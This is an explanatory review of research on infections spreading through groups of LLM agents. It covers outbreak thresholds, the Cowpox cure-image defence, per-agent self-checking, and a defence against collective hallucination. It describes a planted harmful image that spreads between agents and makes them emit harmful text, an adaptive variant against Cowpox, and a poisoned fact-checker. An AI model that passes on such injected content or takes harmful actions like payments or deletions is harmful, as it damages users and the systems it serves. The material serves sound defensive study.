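Many groups of AI agents are monocultures, meaning that every agent uses the same base model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes this as the normal practice, since sharing a model makes the agents more predictable and easier to maintain. A single malicious prompt can then affect all of them, and their agreement can make a bad answer look reliable.

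*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, gives a simple condition for an outbreak. If k agents read each message, and each has a probability p of obeying it and passing it on, one compromised agent compromises an average of

R = k × p

others. As with malware on a network of computers, the message dies out if R is below 1. A defence that makes p ten times smaller therefore achieves nothing if ten times as many agents read each message. On a forum where every agent reads every post, the study calculates that even the most resistant model it covered would pass the threshold once there were more than ten agents.

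If a share m of agents have a defence that protects only its user, and these agents never pass the message on, R falls to k × p × (1 − m). On a forum with 128 agents and p = 0.1, R starts at 12.7, and about 92% of the agents would need the defence to bring R below 1.

### Cowpox, a cure that agents pass on

A defender may control only a few agents if the others run on other people's phones or belong to other companies. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence for this situation and tests it on 128 simulated agents that talk in pairs about images. In each round, half the agents choose an image from their own albums and ask another agent about it. The other agent answers and keeps a copy of the image. An attacker plants one harmful image that agents tend to choose ahead of others and that makes them produce harmful text.

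The Cowpox defence runs on a few agents, which check their own conversations for harmful replies. When they find one, they create a harmless "cure" image that agents choose over the harmful image. Other agents then pick up the cure in conversation and pass it on, with no change to their software.

Without the cure, the share of infected agents, r, changes in each round by

βr(1 − r)/2 − γr

where β is the chance that an infected agent infects the agent it questions, and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers by itself. The 2 is there because an agent asks the questions only half the time. If β is more than twice γ, the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, that is 75%.

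Wu and colleagues prove that the cure eventually reaches every agent if it converts infected agents more readily than the harmful image converts cured ones. This condition does not depend on the number of adopters, so in theory one may be enough, although more adopters would start the recovery sooner. The proof assumes a very large group of agents that retain every conversation. Real agents have limited storage, and an agent loses its immunity when it discards the cure from its album.

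In the main experiment, four of the 128 agents ran Cowpox, or about 3%. The ranges below cover four versions of the attack and two ways of making the cure:

| | No Cowpox agents | Four Cowpox agents |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share infected at one time | 99% to 100% | 55% to 78% |
| Share infected in round 50 | 94% to 99% | 0% to 3% |
| Share infected at least once by round 32 | 94% to 100% | 84% to 92% |

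Four adopters were enough to end the outbreak, but most agents still produced harmful text at some point. If one harmful action, such as sending a payment or deleting files, is enough to cause serious damage, a cure that arrives 20 rounds later is of limited use. With 16 adopters, or one agent in eight, the peak fell to nearly 40%. When the researchers kept four adopters but raised the number of agents to 512, the peak came later and was higher, so a larger group needs more adopters to limit the damage.

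The adopters do not need an especially accurate detector, because a Cowpox agent usually encounters the harmful image several times and has more than one chance to detect it. On a test set of harmful and ordinary replies, missed harmful replies made up 12.5% of all cases after one check and 3.0% after three.

Wu and colleagues also tested a workaround by releasing a new harmful image adapted to the cure. It caused a second outbreak, but with a much lower peak, because some agents were already immune to the new image.

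Most of these tests used one model for all the agents, which makes an outbreak worse. In another test, each agent received one of two models and one of two image-search tools at random. The harmful image spread less well, while Cowpox worked almost as well as before. Diversity hindered the attack more because the cure only has to influence which image an agent chooses, while the harmful image must also make the agent's model produce harmful text.

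Cowpox has a large total benefit but probably a small private one, because an ordinary agent that receives the cure also recovers, without having to check conversations or create images. If the agents belonged to different companies, each company would have a reason to free-ride by leaving that work to the others.

### Does the cure make agents too alike?

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that, as a side effect, Cowpox agents tended to use only one or two cure images, so conversations could become monotonous as these spread. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, consider this a basic flaw. The cure works by making all agents prefer the same image, much as the attack does, and it leaves the harmful image in their albums.

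They measured diversity by the Shannon entropy of the agents' choices. If agents choose equally among ten images, the entropy is 2.3. If they choose one image 90% of the time and divide the rest equally among the other nine, it falls to about 0.54, or 24% of the original value.

Ma and colleagues propose that every agent check itself instead of relying on a shared cure. Before talking to others, the agent simulates several conversations, taking on a different personality in each. A healthy agent chooses different images for different personalities, but an infected one keeps choosing the harmful image. If the images and the replies are both unusually alike, the agent looks for the cause. If its behaviour has just changed, it deletes its newest image. Otherwise, it repeatedly splits its album in half and tests each part until it finds a small group of suspicious images, which it deletes.

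The table gives the entropy of agents' choices over 64 rounds as a share of its value in a group that nobody attacked:

| Model | No defence | Cowpox | Self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 27% | 42% | 100% |
| InstructBLIP | 64% | 61% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 34% | 96% |
| InternVL2 | 14% | 18% | 54% |

Cowpox preserved little diversity, and on InstructBLIP it preserved slightly less than using no defence. Self-checking preserved much more, although nearly half the diversity was still lost on InternVL2.

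Self-checking also stopped the infection earlier. Four of the 128 agents started with the harmful image, and in the worst case only seven were ever infected. In many tests, the agents removed every harmful image before the first conversation. One version of the attack infected between 94.5% and 100% of agents at some point when they used Cowpox, depending on the model, and none when they used self-checking. However, the infection figures for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

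These results compare defences with very different numbers of adopters. Every agent checks itself in the tests by Ma and colleagues, while Cowpox needs only a few agents to take part. If only a share m of agents checked themselves, and those agents never became infected, the earlier formula for the infected share would become 1 − m − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1 again, it gives:

| Share of agents that check themselves | Share of all agents infected in the long run | Share of unprotected agents infected |
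|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 25% | 50% | 67% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is also the private benefit of self-checking, because adopters face no risk. This benefit starts high, so a company would have good reason to adopt self-checking when few others have, but it falls as adoption spreads, and the last agents can free-ride. In this example, 3% adoption would reduce long-run infection only from 75% to 72%. A defender who controls four agents is better off with Cowpox, while one who controls them all can avoid most of the damage with self-checking.

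Self-checking takes more computing time because each agent has to simulate conversations. Using four personalities takes twice as long as one, but with fewer than four the check misses most infected agents. In a test with 800 agents, self-checking caught 88% to 100% of the infected ones and wrongly flagged 6% to 7% of the healthy ones. In another test, it removed 97.7% of harmful images but deleted about a fifth of the harmless ones.

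Ma and colleagues argue that self-checking would be hard to work around because a harmful image spreads when agents choose it repeatedly, and that repetition makes it detectable. That seems plausible, but they did not report a test against an attacker who knows how the check works, whereas Wu and colleagues did for Cowpox. Both defences have been tried only on small models in the same simulated conversations, so neither has been shown to protect agents that read email or write code.

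### Mixed models or an added defence?

False information can spread even among agents that follow their instructions. One agent makes a mistake, others repeat it, and each repetition looks like confirmation. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that protecting individual agents does not stop this, and suggests controls on the channel they share, like the circuit breakers that pause trading on a stock exchange.

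Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested whether a mixture of models or an added defence does more to limit false claims. Groups of six agents answered 1,317 factual questions, reading one another's answers over five rounds. The defence checks claims against an outside source, gives less weight to agents that have made false claims, and temporarily removes the worst ones. The table gives the share of claims that were false or unsupported:

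| Group of six agents | No defence | With the defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPT-5.3 | 14.8% | 9.1% | 39% |
| All Qwen3.8-Max | 10.4% | 6.6% | 37% |
| All DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.8% | 5.7% | 35% |
| Two of each | 11.8% | 7.2% | 39% |

Mixing the models brought no visible benefit. Without the defence, the three single-model groups averaged 11.3%, slightly better than the mixed group's 11.8%. With the defence, they averaged 7.1%, and the mixed group had 7.2%. The defence reduced false claims by more than a third in every group. A deployer who compared only an undefended GPT-5.3 group with a defended mixed group would see a fall from 14.8% to 7.2% and might wrongly credit much of it to diversity. The defence explains part of that fall, and most of the rest comes from replacing some GPT-5.3 agents with more accurate models.

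Small differences in these figures mean little because the paper reports some details inconsistently. The false-claim rate for the full defence is 7.2% in these results but 8.1% elsewhere, and one table lists a different Qwen model. The defence's large, consistent effect is more convincing than any ranking of groups that differ by half a point.

The study also does not rule out that mixing models helps against some attacks. Mixing is more likely to help when an attack depends on a flaw that only some of the models have. Any model can repeat a false claim, whichever model first made it. But the harmful image in the Cowpox experiments had to work on each agent's own model and image-search tool, and mixing them slowed its spread.

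The false-claim rate also depended on the number of agents and how they were connected. Without the defence, it rose from 9.4% with three agents to 15.7% with twelve. It was lowest when the agents were connected in a ring and received messages only from their neighbours, and highest when a few well-connected agents passed information to many others. A deployer can therefore reduce the spread of errors by limiting which agents read each other's messages, without changing any model.

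The outside check contributed most to the defence. Used alone, it reduced the false-claim rate from 11.8% to 8.9%, while giving unreliable agents less weight reduced it to 9.7% and removing the worst agents reduced it to 10.4%. But all six agents depend on this one check. When Jamshidi made it accept false claims, the rate in an undefended group reached 16.4%, higher than when one or two agents were compromised. The comparison is rough, because this attack also injected more false claims than the others. In a separate test, when the check made random errors in 30% of its decisions, the defended group's rate was 11.9%, about the same as with no defence. With errors in 40% of decisions, the rate was 14.2%, worse than with no defence.
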